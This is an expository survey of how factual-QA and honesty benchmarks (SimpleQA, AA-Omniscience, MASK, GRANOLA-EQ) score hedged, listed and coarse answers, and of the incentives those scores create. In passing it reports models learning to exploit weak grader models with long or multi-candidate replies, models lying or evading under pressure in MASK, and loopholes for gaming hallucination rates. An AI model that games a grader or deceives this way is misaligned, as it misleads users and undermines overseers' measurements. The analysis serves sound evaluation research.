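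*AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025) uses a different test. The benchmark has 6,000 questions from fields such as law, health and software engineering, and four grades, including one for partially correct answers. One example question asks who first proposed the "fake barns" thought experiment in philosophy, and the answer key is "Carl Ginet". The model replies that it is not aware of who proposed it, but that it could have been Alvin Goldman or Carl Ginet. This reply is graded as not attempted because the model states that it does not know.

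The grade here depends on the opening disclaimer, because the instructions reserve "not attempted" for refusals, missing answers, requests for more context and explicit statements of ignorance. Without the disclaimer, "Alvin Goldman or Carl Ginet" fits none of these categories. A grader could call it partially correct, because it is accurate but not detailed enough, or incorrect, because it differs in meaning from the key. Only a grade of incorrect would lower the model's score on the benchmark's main index, which treats partially correct answers and abstentions alike.

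Ellinger and Groh do not evaluate answers like "either A or B" as sets of possibilities. They list this as a limitation and acknowledge that such answers can convey useful partial information. Their scoring formula gives an abstention 0, a correct decade 0.36, and an answer that their program can't interpret −1. Their answer detector is told to treat "Possibly York or Bath" as an answer, so it appears to score −1, the same as a wrong city. But a response that says "IDK" and then lists York, Bath and Paris as conflicting possibilities counts as no answer and scores 0.

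The table applies the four sets of instructions to the canal question. Entries with "probably" are inferences from the nearest published example or rule.

| Answer | SimpleQA | SimpleQA Verified | AA-Omniscience | Ellinger and Groh |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "probably 1869" | Correct | Correct | Probably correct | Correct |
| "1869, though some say 1871" | Unclear | Correct | Unclear | Probably −1 |
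| "1869 or 1870" | Probably incorrect | Not attempted | Unclear | Probably −1 |
| "I don't know, but perhaps 1869 or 1870" | Probably incorrect | Not attempted | Not attempted | Probably −1 |
| "in the 1860s" | Not attempted | Not attempted | Probably partially correct | Correct |

It is unclear how to grade an answer that adds "some say 1871" under SimpleQA, because its definition of "incorrect" includes hedged contradictions. For the question about the Dutch goalscorer, Wei and colleagues reject an answer that names Weghorst and adds "I think van Dijk scored, but I am not totally sure". The model suggests the second name itself in that answer, while "some say 1871" only reports what others think. A grader could still easily treat the two alike.

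"1869 or 1870" and "in the 1860s" are both less specific than the key, but only SimpleQA Verified clearly gives them the same grade. Ellinger and Groh's scoring gives credit for the decade and probably deducts a full point for "1869 or 1870", even though it is narrower. This seems to be because a decade looks like a single, less detailed answer, while "1869 or 1870" looks like two answers, one of them wrong.

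### What a commitment rule prevents, and what it costs

Haas and colleagues introduced the commitment rule so that models would not benefit from listing guesses. Suppose a model gives 1869 a probability of 50%, 1870 a probability of 30% and 1868 a probability of 20%. If it has to choose one year, it will be right half the time. But if the grader accepts any response that mentions the key, the model can name all three years and always get the mark.

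A strict one-way rule rejects such lists, because "1868, 1869 or 1870" does not entail "1869". But the grader is usually a language model, and it may accept a list because the right year appears in it. This matters more when the grades are also used for training. *Revealing Behavioral Plasticity in Large Language Models* (2026) uses SimpleQA's grading instructions to assign training rewards of 1 for a correct answer and 0 for anything else. It warns that weaker graders may mark very long wrong responses as correct, which the model being trained can learn to exploit.

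*Learning to Simulate Human Dialogue* (2026) reports something close to the listing strategy. The researchers trained models to continue conversations, with a small language model as the judge, and some models learned to include several alternative replies in parentheses. Filters stopped some of the simpler tricks, while a reward based on length led to new ones. The tricks worked less well on a much stronger judge. This is only indirect evidence because the task was dialogue, not factual questions, but it shows that models can learn to list alternatives without anyone suggesting it.

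The rule discards partial knowledge. The answer "1869 or 1870" excludes every other year, but it gets the same grade as "I don't know". As with the original SimpleQA, the published results don't show how often this happens. Haas and colleagues report "Hedged" rates of 1.1% for Gemini 2.5 Pro and 64.5% for Claude Opus 4, but these appear to cover every response graded not attempted, including plain abstentions.

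A model can also satisfy the rule easily by claiming a preference it doesn't have. The grader marks "1869 or 1870, more likely 1869" the same as "1869", because the answer commits to a candidate. A model that considers the two years equally likely can therefore be marked correct half the time. Wei and colleagues acknowledge that the F-score rewards guessing when a model is more than 50% sure, so a model with even a slight preference scores better by stating it than by giving both years.

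### Dividing the credit among the candidates

An alternative is to give a list some credit, but less the more candidates it names. Researchers have long used such scores for classifiers (programs that assign each case to one of a fixed set of categories) when the programs may return more than one category. Under discounted accuracy, a prediction that names m categories gets 1/m if the right one is among them, and 0 otherwise. "1869 or 1870" would get 1/2, and "1868, 1869 or 1870" would get 1/3.

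This removes the incentive to list guesses. Let p₁ be the probability of the model's best candidate, p₂ that of the next best, and so on. If the model names its m best candidates, its expected credit is

(p₁ + p₂ + … + pₘ) ÷ m,

which is the average of those probabilities. An average can't be larger than its largest member, so the model never does better than by naming its best candidate alone. In the example with 50%, 30% and 20%, one year earns 0.5 on average, two earn 0.4 and three earn 0.33.

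But by the same calculation, a model can't raise its expected score by naming two years instead of the likelier one. At best it breaks even, when the two are equally likely. *Credal Classification based on AODE and compression coefficients* (2012) illustrates the problem with two doctors who both earn an expected credit of 1/2 per visit. The first picks one of two diagnoses at random, and the second always says that it could be either. The second is open about not knowing, and a hospital that dislikes risk would prefer a steady 1/2 to a gamble between 0 and 1.

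That paper's remedy is to give a pair that contains the correct answer more than half the credit, between 0.65 and 0.8. Suppose a model assigns a 60% probability to 1869 and 40% to 1870. Its expected score is 0.6 for naming only 1869 and at least 0.65 for naming both, so it should name both. If the probability of 1869 is 70%, the model should still name both if a pair earns 0.8, but only 1869 if a pair earns 0.65.

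This brings back some of the incentive to list guesses. A model with two candidates at 10% each expects 0.10 from naming one of them and 0.13 from naming both, even at the lower rate. The choice of bonus is a compromise between rewarding candour and rewarding lists. *Efficient Set-Valued Prediction in Multi-Class Classification* (2019) describes a family of such scores, written as a function g(s) of the number s of categories named. Discounted accuracy is g(s) = 1/s. At the other extreme, g(s) = 1 gives full credit to any list that includes the right answer. In between is

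g(s) = (1 + β²) ÷ (β² + s),

where a larger β makes the score more tolerant of long lists. With β = 1, a correct pair gets 2/3 and a correct list of ten gets 2/11. Scores that add a bonus to discounted accuracy are still in common use, according to *Compact set-valued deep ensembling in multi-class classification* (2026).

A classifier has a fixed set of categories, so counting the ones it names is easy. For an open question, the categories have to come from the question's wording. If the question is "In what year did the canal open?", "1869 or 1870" names two years and gets 1/2, while "in the 1860s" covers ten and gets 1/10. If the question asks for the decade, "1869 or 1870" still gets 1/2 because the two years fall in different decades, and "in the 1860s" gets 1. This method treats ranges and lists alike, which most published grading rules don't do. It works less well for people and places,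 since nobody can say how many candidates "an American philosopher" leaves open.

Scores based only on the number of candidates also give "1869 or 1969" as much credit as "1869 or 1870". *How Much Imprecision is Enough Imprecision in my Classifier?* (2026) accepts this simplification but notes that it fails when some errors are catastrophic. The people who rely on the answers then have to say how useful each possible set would be to them, which is probably too much work for a question like the date of a canal.

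Another option is to replace the list with the narrowest standard category that includes all its members. Ellinger and Groh do something similar for places when building their training data. If a response locates an event both in Munich and in North Rhine-Westphalia, a different part of Germany, they record "Germany". A weakness of this method is that equally precise answers can be replaced by categories of very different sizes. "1868 or 1869" becomes "the 1860s", but "1869 or 1870" becomes "the nineteenth century" because the two years fall in different decades.

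### Statements that leave a proposition undecided

Tests of honesty raise the same problem, except that they compare responses with the model's beliefs instead of an answer key. *The MASK Benchmark* (Ren, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025) tests whether models contradict their own beliefs under pressure. Each of the 1,500 examples has a proposition with a gap, such as "The US poverty rate in 2020 was {value}". In most of them, the researchers establish what the model believes by asking it neutral questions several times. They also give the model a reason to say something false, for example by making it a press officer with a client to protect. Another language model then works out how each response fills the gap.

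Statements like "some people say" don't commit to an answer, and the instructions class them as having no clear resolution, whereas "all scientific evidence indicates" counts as a definite claim. If a model is noncommittal under pressure, Ren and colleagues record the response as evasive rather than as a lie. That is reasonable, because the model hasn't asserted anything it disbelieves.

However, Ren and colleagues' honesty score is 1 − P(lie), so evasion raises it as much as honesty does. Claude 3.7 Sonnet was explicitly honest in 47.6% of cases and lied in 26.6%, while Llama 3.1 405B was explicitly honest in only 21.6% and lied in 28.0%. Their scores are nearly the same, 73.4% and 72.0%, because Llama was evasive or had no consistent belief in about half the cases. The highest score, 86.9%, went to a Llama model with one billion parameters that was explicitly honest in 13.9% of cases. Ren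 and colleagues knew that small models might benefit in this way, and they also report a version of the score that excludes cases without a consistent belief.

A reader's comment on the LessWrong post *The MASK Benchmark* proposes also leaving out evasive responses and dividing the number of honest cases by the total of honest and dishonest ones. On the figures above, Claude 3.7 Sonnet would score 64% and Llama 3.1 405B 44%. This separates the two models, but it would give a perfect score to a model that was honest once and evasive every other time. Reporting the honest, undecided and dishonest shares side by side avoids both problems.

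Coarser statements need more care than evasive ones. Ren and colleagues define a lie as a statement S that differs from the belief B and is made with the intention that someone accept S as true. Under a literal reading, a model that believes the canal opened in 1869 would be lying if it said "in the 1860s", because the two differ. But anyone who believes it opened in 1869 also believes it opened in the 1860s. A better definition would require S to contradict B. Under that definition, "1869 or 1870" isn't a lie either, although a model that knows the year and says this is withholding something. MASK is designed not to measure such omissions.

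The public version of the test in Inspect Evals' *MASK* treats each numerical estimate as a range, widens it by 5% and checks whether the range for the model's belief overlaps the range for its statement. (This tolerance would be useless for calendar years, since 5% of 1869 is 93 years.) If a model believes the poverty rate was 11.4% and says "between 5% and 50%", the ranges overlap and the statement apparently counts as honest. But a vague reply to a yes-or-no proposition counts as evasive. So a model can avoid the "evasive" label on numerical questions by giving a range wide enough to include almost anything.

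If a model's neutral answers are inconsistent, Ren and colleagues record it as having no belief, so nothing it says under pressure can count as a lie. But a model that wavers between 1869 and 1870 does believe that the canal opened in one of those years. If it says "1920" under pressure, it asserts something it believes is false. To catch this, a scorer would have to record the belief as "1869 or 1870" and check whether the statement contradicts it.

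## Partial credit for coarser answers

Most of the rules so far give "in the 1860s" either full marks or none. A partial-credit scheme has to decide how much a decade should score compared with a year, a full date and "I don't know". These scores also determine what a model should answer when it can give the year reliably but not the day. Three published schemes use very different scores.

### A partial grade worth zero

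AA-Omniscience sorts answers into four grades. If c answers are correct, p partially correct and i incorrect, and the model abstains on a questions, its main index is

index = 100 × (c − i) ÷ (c + p + i + a).

A correct answer scores +1, an incorrect answer −1, and a partially correct answer 0, the same as an abstention. A coarse answer graded as partially correct therefore avoids the penalty but earns no credit.

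Jackson and colleagues reserve this grade for answers that are accurate and nearly complete but at the wrong level of detail. Four of their examples show how the grader should apply it.

| Key | Answer | Grade | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| "24.8" | "25" | Partially correct | Not detailed enough |
| "28" (in millions) | "28.1 million" | Partially correct | More detail than required |
| "100 million" | "100.2 million" | Correct | Agrees with the key to its last significant figure |
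| "1.5.0" | "1.5" | Incorrect | "Correct but incomplete" |

The second and third rows are hard to reconcile. Both answers give one more digit than the key and round to it. If 100.2 agrees with 100 to the last significant figure, then so does 28.1 with 28, yet only one of them gets a point.

The last row concerns a version of the programming library NumPy, and the question asked for all three parts of the version number. The instructions require version numbers to match exactly, which makes sense because "1.5" could mean any release in the 1.5 series. But the reason given for the grade is close to the instructions' own definition of a partially correct answer. The question with the key "24.8", about the heating value of a fuel, also specified a format (one decimal place). Both answers have fewer digits than their keys, but "25" scores 0 and "1.5" scores −1.

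If the key is "17 November 1869", a grader who follows the example of "25" will mark "1869" partially correct, while one who follows the example of "1.5" will mark it incorrect. If the key is "1869", it is unclear how to grade the full date, because the instructions class answers with more detail than the key as partially correct but also accept "NAS, which stands for Network of Action Situations" for the key "NAS".

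### How partial answers lower the hallucination rate

AA-Omniscience also reports a hallucination rate, which is the share of incorrect answers among all responses that were not fully correct:

hallucination rate = i ÷ (p + i + a).

Partially correct answers appear only in the denominator of the hallucination rate, so they lower it. Suppose a model answers 40 of 100 questions correctly and 30 incorrectly, and abstains on the other 30. Its index is 10 and its hallucination rate is 30 ÷ 60, or 50%. If it replaces 20 wrong years with correct decades, and the grader marks these partially correct, the index rises to 30 and the rate falls to 10 ÷ 60, or 17%. Both changes seem right because the model makes fewer false statements.

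Suppose the model instead replaces 20 of its *correct* years with decades. The index falls to −10, as it should. But the hallucination rate also falls, to 30 ÷ 80, or 37.5%, although the model makes just as many false statements and gives less information. Replacing those correct years with "I don't know" would have the same effect.

Artificial Analysis, the testing firm behind the benchmark, still uses this formula. In *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, the October 2026 version, Google's Gemini 4 Argon (4%) and Gemini 4 Carbon (11%) have the lowest hallucination rates, followed by Command A+ (14%). Other leading models have much higher rates. In September, before the revision, Artificial Analysis (2026) measured 51% for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra at maximum effort, down from 92% for its predecessor.

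These rates do not show how many answers were partially correct. Gemini 4 Carbon has an index of 54 (now called the Net Score) and a hallucination rate of 11%, which imply that it answered about 59% of the questions correctly and 5% incorrectly. On the rest, over a third of the questions, it either abstained or gave a partially correct answer. The figures would be the same whether a model said "I don't know" whenever it was unsure or gave the correct decade instead.

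The hallucination rate can also be high for a model that knows a great deal. Claude Fable 5.1 has the highest accuracy in the October results, 68%, and a Net Score of 46, so it answered about 22% of all questions incorrectly. But its hallucination rate is roughly 22 ÷ 32, or 69%, because the denominator includes only the 32% of questions it didn't answer correctly. The lowest rate on an earlier 2026 version of Jackson and colleagues' results page was 1%, for MiniCPM5-1B, a very small model. That model presumably abstained on nearly everything it didn't know, though frequent vague answers would have given the same result.

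This matters for the firm's overall ranking of models, the Intelligence Index. Raschka's *AA Intelligence Index* lists the weights in version 5.0, where accuracy on AA-Omniscience counts for 10% of the total and the "non-hallucination rate", which I assume is 100% minus the hallucination rate, counts for 5%. If Claude Fable 5.1 had given coarse answers to some of the questions it now answers correctly, enough to lower its accuracy from 68% to 67%, its total would fall by 0.10 points. But its hallucination rate would also fall, from 22 ÷ 32 to 22 ÷ 33, which would add 0.10 points and cancel the loss. A model with 80% correct and 15% incorrect answers would gain nearly 0.08 points overall from the same change. Developers are unlikely to exploit this deliberately, but it is an odd property for a measure of reliability.

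### An ordered list of keys

Yona and colleagues replace the single key with a list of correct answers, from the most specific to the coarsest. For "Where was Fiona Lewis born?" the list is "Westcliff-on-Sea", "Essex" and "England". To make the lists, they took an existing set of questions, looked up short descriptions of the people and places involved in Wikidata, and had Google's PaLM 2 write the coarser answers. Their benchmark, GRANOLA-EQ, has 12,452 questions with an average of 2.9 answers each.

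The grader looks for the finest key that the answer matches. If that key is number i on the list, then

- **accuracy** is 1, whatever i is; and
- **informativeness** is exp(−λ(i − 1)), where λ controls how quickly the credit falls.

If an answer matches no key, its accuracy and informativeness are both 0. With λ = 0.5, an answer that matches the first key has an informativeness of 1, the second 0.61 and the third 0.37. An abstention also has an informativeness of 0, but the accuracy calculation excludes it.

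A key's position on the list only roughly indicates how informative it is. Suppose the list for the canal is "17 November 1869", "November 1869" and "1869". The year is third and earns 0.37. If PaLM 2 had left out "November 1869", the year would be second and earn 0.61, even though the tested model's answer would be the same. This happens in practice, since about 20% of the questions have two keys, 60% have three and 15% have four or more.

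A bigger problem is how the grader matches an answer to a key. It counts a match if their token F1, the measure of shared words described in the first section, exceeds a threshold τ. The table gives the scores for three answers about the canal.

| Answer | F1 with "17 November 1869" | F1 with "November 1869" | F1 with "1869" |
|---|---|---|---|
| "17 March 1869" | 0.67 | 0.40 | 0.50 |
| "1869" | 0.50 | 0.67 | 1.00 |
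| "in 1869" | 0.40 | 0.50 | 0.67 |

The false date "17 March 1869" overlaps more with the finest key than with the coarse key "1869", because it shares both the "17" and the year with the finest key. The grader takes the finest key that passes, so this date gets full informativeness at any threshold below two thirds. A threshold of two thirds or more rejects it but also rejects the true answer "in 1869", whose best score is the same, so no threshold grades both answers correctly.

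The definition does not set a value for the threshold τ. The paper's examples include matches at 0.40 ("London" for the key "London Borough of Sutton") and 0.50, so the threshold seems to be low. With a threshold that low, even the plain answer "1869" would match "17 November 1869" and get full informativeness, as if the model had given the day.

This doesn't directly affect the published results, because none of GRANOLA-EQ's 16 question types has a date as its answer, although the paper's opening example, the birth date of Mark Bils, does. But scoring descriptions of people by word overlap has a similar weakness. One list contains "an American playwright", and the wrong answer "a British playwright" would score 0.50 against it. Replacing word overlap with a better test would fix this without changing the rest of the scheme.

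### Credit for reducing uncertainty

Ellinger and Groh do not count steps on a list. They measure how far an answer narrows down the possibilities. The credit for a correct answer is its normalised information gain:

G = log(U₀ ÷ U) ÷ log(U₀ ÷ U₁),

where U₀ is the uncertainty before the answer, U is the uncertainty that remains after it and U₁ is the uncertainty after the most precise possible answer. For dates, U₀ is 1,000 years and U₁ is one day. A year is therefore worth log(1,000) ÷ log(365,000), or 0.54.

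| Correct answer | Remaining uncertainty | Credit |
|---|---|---|
| Century | 100 years | 0.18 |
| Decade | 10 years | 0.36 |
| Year | 1 year | 0.54 |
| Month | 1/12 of a year | 0.73 |
| Day | 1/365 of a year | 1.00 |

Because the scale is logarithmic, each tenfold narrowing adds 0.18 to the score. An answer such as "in the second millennium" leaves all 1,000 years open, so it earns nothing, the same as an abstention. Scoring it this way closes the loophole that made the reverse rule unusable.

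For places, the researchers base credit on how many cities an answer leaves possible. Their data include 1,092 cities where well-known people were born or died. Naming the right country leaves 32 of these on average, which earns 0.51. The right continent earns 0.18 and the right region 0.80. These values depend on the people in the data set, whereas a year has 365 days in any data set.

An incorrect answer scores −1 however close it is. If the key is "17 November 1869", the answer "17 March 1869" scores −1, the same as "1492", although the year alone would have earned 0.54. The scheme avoids the problem with token F1 because the program compares dates, not words. However, it doesn't adjust credit for how specific the key is. If Wikidata records only a year, a model that gives that year matches the key fully but still earns 0.54. Average scores are therefore lower for a set of ancient figures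 than for a set of modern ones, even if the model answers both perfectly. Dividing each score by the highest score its key allows would fix this. With the key "1869", the year would then earn 1 and "in the 1860s" would earn 0.67.

### What an unsure model should say

Suppose the question is "On what date did the Suez Canal open?", the key is "17 November 1869", and a model assigns 95% probability to the year and 40% to the day. It can give the full date, only the year, or abstain. Which option has the highest expected score?

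Under Ellinger and Groh's scheme, the full date has a 40% chance of earning 1 and a 60% chance of earning −1, for an expected score of −0.20. The year has a 95% chance of earning 0.54 and a 5% chance of earning −1, for an expected score of 0.46, so the model should give the year.

The table shows the same calculation for the other schemes. It assumes that the AA-Omniscience grader marks "1869" partially correct, and that the GRANOLA grader recognises the level of each answer instead of counting shared words.

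| Score | Full date | Year | Abstain | Best choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SimpleQA, share correct | 0.40 | 0 | 0 | Full date |
| AA-Omniscience index ÷ 100 | −0.20 | −0.05 | 0 | Abstain |
| GRANOLA accuracy | 0.40 | 0.95 | Left out | Year |
| GRANOLA informativeness, λ = 0.25 | 0.40 | 0.58 | 0 | Year |
| GRANOLA informativeness, λ = 0.5 | 0.40 | 0.35 | 0 | Full date |
| Ellinger and Groh's utility | −0.20 | 0.46 | 0 | Year |

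The share of correct answers rewards guessing at any level of confidence, because a wrong date scores no worse than no answer. SimpleQA's F-score is meant to discourage guessing, but it does so only slightly. Wei and colleagues give 50% confidence as the threshold for guessing, but a guess can raise the expected score at well below that. Each extra attempt adds 1 to the F-score's denominator, right or wrong, so a guess raises the expected score if its chance of being correct is more than half the current F-score. For a model with an F-score of 45%, that means any chance above 22.5%. The model in this example should therefore guess the day unless its F-score is already 80% or more.

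The AA-Omniscience index instead favors abstaining. The year has a 95% chance of being true, but the model gets nothing if it is true and loses a point if it is false. Even a model that is 99% sure of the year would score better on average by saying "I don't know", and one that is completely certain gains nothing by answering. This seems wrong for users, who would surely prefer "1869" to no answer. Awarding a small number of points, w, for each partially correct answer would fix this. At 95% confidence, giving the year would beat abstaining if 0.95w exceeded 0.05, so a weight of 0.06 would be enough.

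Jackson and colleagues note that abstaining on every question would have ranked fourth among the 36 models they first tested, and suggest that a future version of the firm's index could reduce the penalty for a wrong answer to half a point. The full date would then have an expected score of 0.40 − 0.30, or 0.10, and become the best choice, even though it is more likely wrong than right. The best choice under the current index is to abstain, so neither version favors giving just the year.

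Under GRANOLA's informativeness score, the year is better than the full date only if λ is below about 0.43, or below 0.86 if the list had no entry for the month. A score that depends so heavily on a free parameter should be reported with that parameter's value, and ideally with results for several values. The accuracy score has no such parameter, but it favours the coarsest key on the list, because that is always the safest answer. Yona and colleagues therefore report both scores, which is sensible, but a reader who wants a single ranking still has to decide how to combine them.

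Under Ellinger and Groh's scheme, giving an answer with credit G is better than abstaining if the model's confidence in it is above 1 ÷ (1 + G). This threshold is 50% for a day, 65% for a year, 74% for a decade and 85% for a century. Coarser answers need more confidence because they earn less when right and lose just as much when wrong. Giving the day is better than giving the year if the model's confidence in the day is more than 77% of its confidence in the year, which means above 73% in the example.

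Those thresholds depend on the penalty of −1, which the researchers chose because a wrong answer may mislead someone and an abstention won't. If errors scored 0, the threshold for giving the day in the example would be 51%. The penalty also affects which models look better. After training Ministral 3 3B to adapt its answers, Ellinger and Groh found that its score on places (multiplied by 100) rose from −12.0 to 4.8 with the penalty but fell from 43.9 to 11.1 without it. The trained model made fewer errors but gave less information, so whether the training helped with places depends on how bad an error is.

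Wei and colleagues point out that anyone can set the penalty to suit a purpose. If a wrong answer loses k points and a right one earns 1, a model should answer only if its confidence is above k ÷ (1 + k). A penalty of 9 therefore requires confidence above 90%. Partial credit also requires choosing how much each coarser level is worth, and this choice interacts with the penalty. With a penalty of 9, the year in the example would have an expected score of 0.51 − 0.45, or 0.06, which is barely better than abstaining.

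### Training models to choose the level

A model can follow these incentives only if it can estimate its confidence at each level of specificity. One way to do this is to sample several answers to the same question. In DRAG, a method proposed by Yona and colleagues, a language model then replaces the samples with the most specific answer consistent with all of them. For example, it should replace "Hamburg", "Hamburg", "Bonn" and "Berlin" with "Germany". If the answers have nothing meaningful in common, DRAG abstains.

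Ellinger and Groh use the same idea in training. They sample 20 answers to each question and find the most precise value that at least 16 of them support. If 18 of the answers name a day in 1869 but disagree about which, the model learns to answer "1869". If no value has that much support, it learns to say "I don't know". This 80% threshold is stricter than the 65% that their own utility requires for a year, but it gave the best average utility on their development data of the four thresholds they compared.

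Coarsening removes details that a model is unsure of, so it can't help when the model is consistently wrong. All 20 samples from one model gave 1898 as the birth year of the chemist Harold Urey, who was born in 1893. Before training, the model gave a full date in 1898, and afterwards it gave only the year, which was still wrong.

Cohen, Biswas and de Melo's *InFact* (2025) takes the opposite approach. As Ellinger and Groh describe it, one stage of the training replaces correct but coarse answers with finer correct ones, and incorrect answers with abstentions. A model that says "in the 1860s" could thus learn to say "17 November 1869". This is an improvement if the model already knew the date. Otherwise, it is being trained to state a detail it doesn't know, and Ellinger and Groh cite earlier evidence that teaching models new facts this way may make them hallucinate more. *InFact* reports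 that informativeness rose on GRANOLA's questions. But its evaluation scores both errors and abstentions as 0, so that score alone would not show whether the model had started giving false details where it used to abstain.

### Truth against content

The philosopher Isaac Levi treated a similar choice in *Gambling with Truth* (1967). He asked what an inquirer should accept when the aim is both to avoid error and to gain information. Suppose there are n possible answers, such as n years, and a statement leaves m of them open. In Levi's theory, the expected value of accepting the statement is

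P − q × (m ÷ n),

where P is the probability that it is true and q, between 0 and 1, expresses how much the inquirer cares about information. Because q can't exceed 1, no false statement is ever worth more than a true one, however informative it is.

It follows that the inquirer should rule out a year if its probability is below q ÷ n, and leave it open otherwise. Suppose the earlier model, which gives 1869 a probability of 50%, 1870 30% and 1868 20%, started with 20 possible years. Even with q = 1, the boldest setting, it should rule out only years with a probability below 5%, so it should answer "1868, 1869 or 1870". Under discounted accuracy, its best answer would be 1869 alone.

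Levi's formula measures content by the share of possibilities that a statement rules out, so a year scores almost as high as an exact date. Out of the 365,000 days in a millennium, "1869" rules out 99.9%, and the exact date can add only 0.1%. A model would therefore give the day only if it were nearly as sure of it as of the year. On Ellinger and Groh's logarithmic scale, going from the year to the day adds 0.46, almost as much as going from the millennium to the year. The logarithmic scale seems closer to how people use dates, since someone planning an anniversary benefits a lot from knowing the day, though Levi's measure may be closer for someone drawing a timeline of the century.

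Experiments suggest that people value precision even more than either formula does. The psychologist Ilan Yaniv and the statistician Dean Foster (1995) showed people pairs of estimates, each given as a range, together with the true value, and asked which was better. People often preferred a narrow range that just missed the truth to a very wide one that contained it. Yaniv and Foster described these preferences with a simple formula, in which a lower result is better:

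|truth − midpoint| ÷ width + k × ln(width).

The first part measures the error relative to the precision claimed, and the second penalizes width. Suppose one person says that the canal opened "between 1870 and 1874" and another says "between 1800 and 1900". With k = 1, the first range scores 0.75 + 1.39 = 2.14 and the second scores 0.19 + 4.61 = 4.80. Lower scores are better, so the first range beats the second even though it is false, and it does so for any k above about 0.17.

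None of the three marking schemes could produce this result, since all of them give any false answer the lowest available score. That is probably right for a benchmark. People who see the true value beside an estimate can tell how close it was, but someone who asks a model when the canal opened sees only "between 1870 and 1874" and will believe something false. Still, the experiments suggest a risk in training models on human ratings. If raters like precise answers even when they are slightly wrong, models may learn to give more precise answers than they can support.

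### Coarse answers that anyone could guess

One objection to giving partial credit for coarser answers is that they are easy to guess. A model asked who wrote *Henriade* can say "an author" without having heard of it. Yona and colleagues acknowledge the problem with a less trivial example. "Russia" is a good guess for the birthplace of someone with a Russian-sounding name, but the city is much harder to guess.

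Ellinger and Groh tested such answers by writing one empty answer for each type of question, such as "was written by an author" or "was married to someone", and comparing it with the answers of four models before and after training. Their rule ranked a correct answer above an abstention, an abstention above an incorrect answer, and the finer of two correct answers above the coarser. The empty answers won more often than they lost against every model, trained or not. Against the trained version of Qwen3.5-9B, they won 48% of the comparisons and lost 33%. Always answering "I don't know" also beat six of the eight versions. These are fairly small models on difficult questions, so the strongest models would do better. But the result shows that a rule that only ranks answers, without measuring how much better one is, can put a statement with no content ahead of a model that is right more than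 half the time, as the trained Qwen was.

The simplest correction is to exclude trivial answers from the list of keys. Yona and colleagues call an answer trivial if someone could produce it from the question with the name removed. "Earth" is trivial for "Where was [X] born?", and so is "a person" for "Who wrote [X]?" They told PaLM 2 to stop before it reached such answers and deleted any that appeared on a fixed list. In a manual check of 124 questions, 6% still had one, such as "a music label" for a question about which label represents a singer. This correction doesn't exclude "Russia", because that guess is based on the name.

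A penalty for errors deters blind guesses but not safe ones. Under Ellinger and Groh's utility, picking one of ten decades at random has an expected score of 0.1 × 0.36 − 0.9, or −0.86. But a model that has never encountered the Suez Canal could still reason that great canals for steamships date mostly from the nineteenth century. If it is 90% sure, answering with the century scores 0.16 − 0.10, or 0.06, on average. That the gain is so small is a point in favour of the logarithmic scale. On GRANOLA's accuracy score, the same guess would score 0.90 on average if the century were on the list.

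Another option is the kind of correction that examiners use for multiple-choice tests. Let g be the share of questions that a guesser gets right at a given level, and s the share that the model gets right. The corrected score is

(s − g) ÷ (1 − g).

Suppose a guesser who always answers "the nineteenth century" is right for 60% of the canals in a test. If a model gets the century right for 90%, its corrected score is (0.90 − 0.60) ÷ (1 − 0.60), or 0.75. A model that does no better than the guesser scores 0. This correction works for a whole test but can't show which of the model's answers were guesses.

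The information-gain scheme currently assumes that all days in a thousand years are equally likely, and that all 1,092 cities are too, which the researchers list as a limitation. A scorer could correct this for each question by starting from what a well-informed guesser would expect and giving more credit for less likely correct answers. If the guesser already gives the nineteenth century a probability of 80%, naming it provides log(1 ÷ 0.8) of information instead of log(10), about a tenth as much. Correctly answering "Russia" would earn little for a person with a Russian name and a lot for someone whose name suggests Brazil. The exact day would keep nearly all its value, because hardly anyone could guess it.

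The difficulty is deciding what the guesser knows. One could ask a language model the question with the name removed and use the spread of its answers, but this would again leave out guesses based on the name. If the name stays in, the model may consistently give the correct date, which would then earn almost no credit.

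## How far graders agree and how much the rule changes scores

Any scheme that scores "in the 1860s" below "1869" needs a grader that can tell which answer is more specific. A simple program can do this for dates. Ellinger and Groh read dates with fixed rules, and all 25 of the results they checked by hand were right. No such program exists for comparing "Katharine Ross" with "a Canadian actress and producer" as answers to whom an actor married, so someone has to judge, and people agree only moderately.

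### Which of two answers is more specific

Ellinger and Groh had two annotators separately compare how specific the answers were in 200 pairs. Each pair came from one model answering the same question before and after training to adapt its level of detail. The annotators ignored whether the answers were true and chose one of five labels for each pair: the first answer is more specific, the second is more specific, both are equally specific, the two can't be compared, or at least one answer abstains. They chose the same label for 68% of the pairs.

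Some of that agreement would arise by luck. Cohen's κ (kappa) removes it:

κ = (p − c) ÷ (1 − c),

where p is the share of cases on which two graders agree and c is the share expected if each had handed out labels at random in their usual proportions. The formula has the same form as the correction for guessing in the previous section. Perfect agreement gives 1 and chance agreement gives 0. The annotators' κ was 0.55, which implies that c was about 29%.

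People seem to agree more on whether an answer is correct than on how specific it is. In the study by Feng and colleagues, two annotators who looked up the facts reached a κ of 0.74 on correctness for 400 answers. The comparison is rough, because κ depends on the number of labels and how often each one occurs. But a difference is plausible, since annotators can look up whether a canal opened in 1869 but not whether "a French author" is as specific as "a novelist".

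Ellinger and Groh's annotators then discussed their disagreements and settled on final labels. The trained model's answer was coarser in 65 pairs, equally fine in 80 and finer in 17. In the other 38, the answers weren't comparable or one was an abstention. OpenAI's GPT-6 Luna, given the same instructions, matched 73.5% of the final labels (κ = 0.62). The annotators' κ of 0.55 compares their labels from before the discussion, so the model's higher κ against the final labels doesn't show that it judges better than a person.

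On the 162 pairs that people could put in order, Luna agreed slightly more often (75.3%), but its κ was lower (0.57). Half of those pairs are labeled "equally fine", which raises chance agreement from 30% to about 42%.

### Granuscore

A language model needs both answers in front of it to compare them. Ellinger, Fichtl and colleagues (2026), in *Granuscore*, propose a measure that scores a single text from 0 to 100, with higher scores for coarser wording. "Tony Hawk was born in San Diego" scores 29, the same sentence with "California" scores 40, and with "the United States" 55. The method has five steps:

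1. A program picks out the noun phrases, such as "Tony Hawk" and "San Diego".
2. A language model places each phrase in a hyperbolic space, where the available room grows rapidly with distance from the centre. The model learned from WordNet, a database that arranges nouns from general to specific, so general concepts lie near the centre and specific ones further out.
3. The program records each phrase's distance from the centre and its position relative to 999 fixed reference phrases.
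4. Decision trees trained on the ordered answer lists of GRANOLA-EQ turn these numbers into a level of detail, which the program converts to a percentile among about 119,000 WordNet nouns.
5. The sentence's score is the average over its noun phrases.

Granuscore put two answers from the same list in the right order 89% of the time on lists that were not in its training data. Ordering them by word count was right 52% of the time, close to chance.

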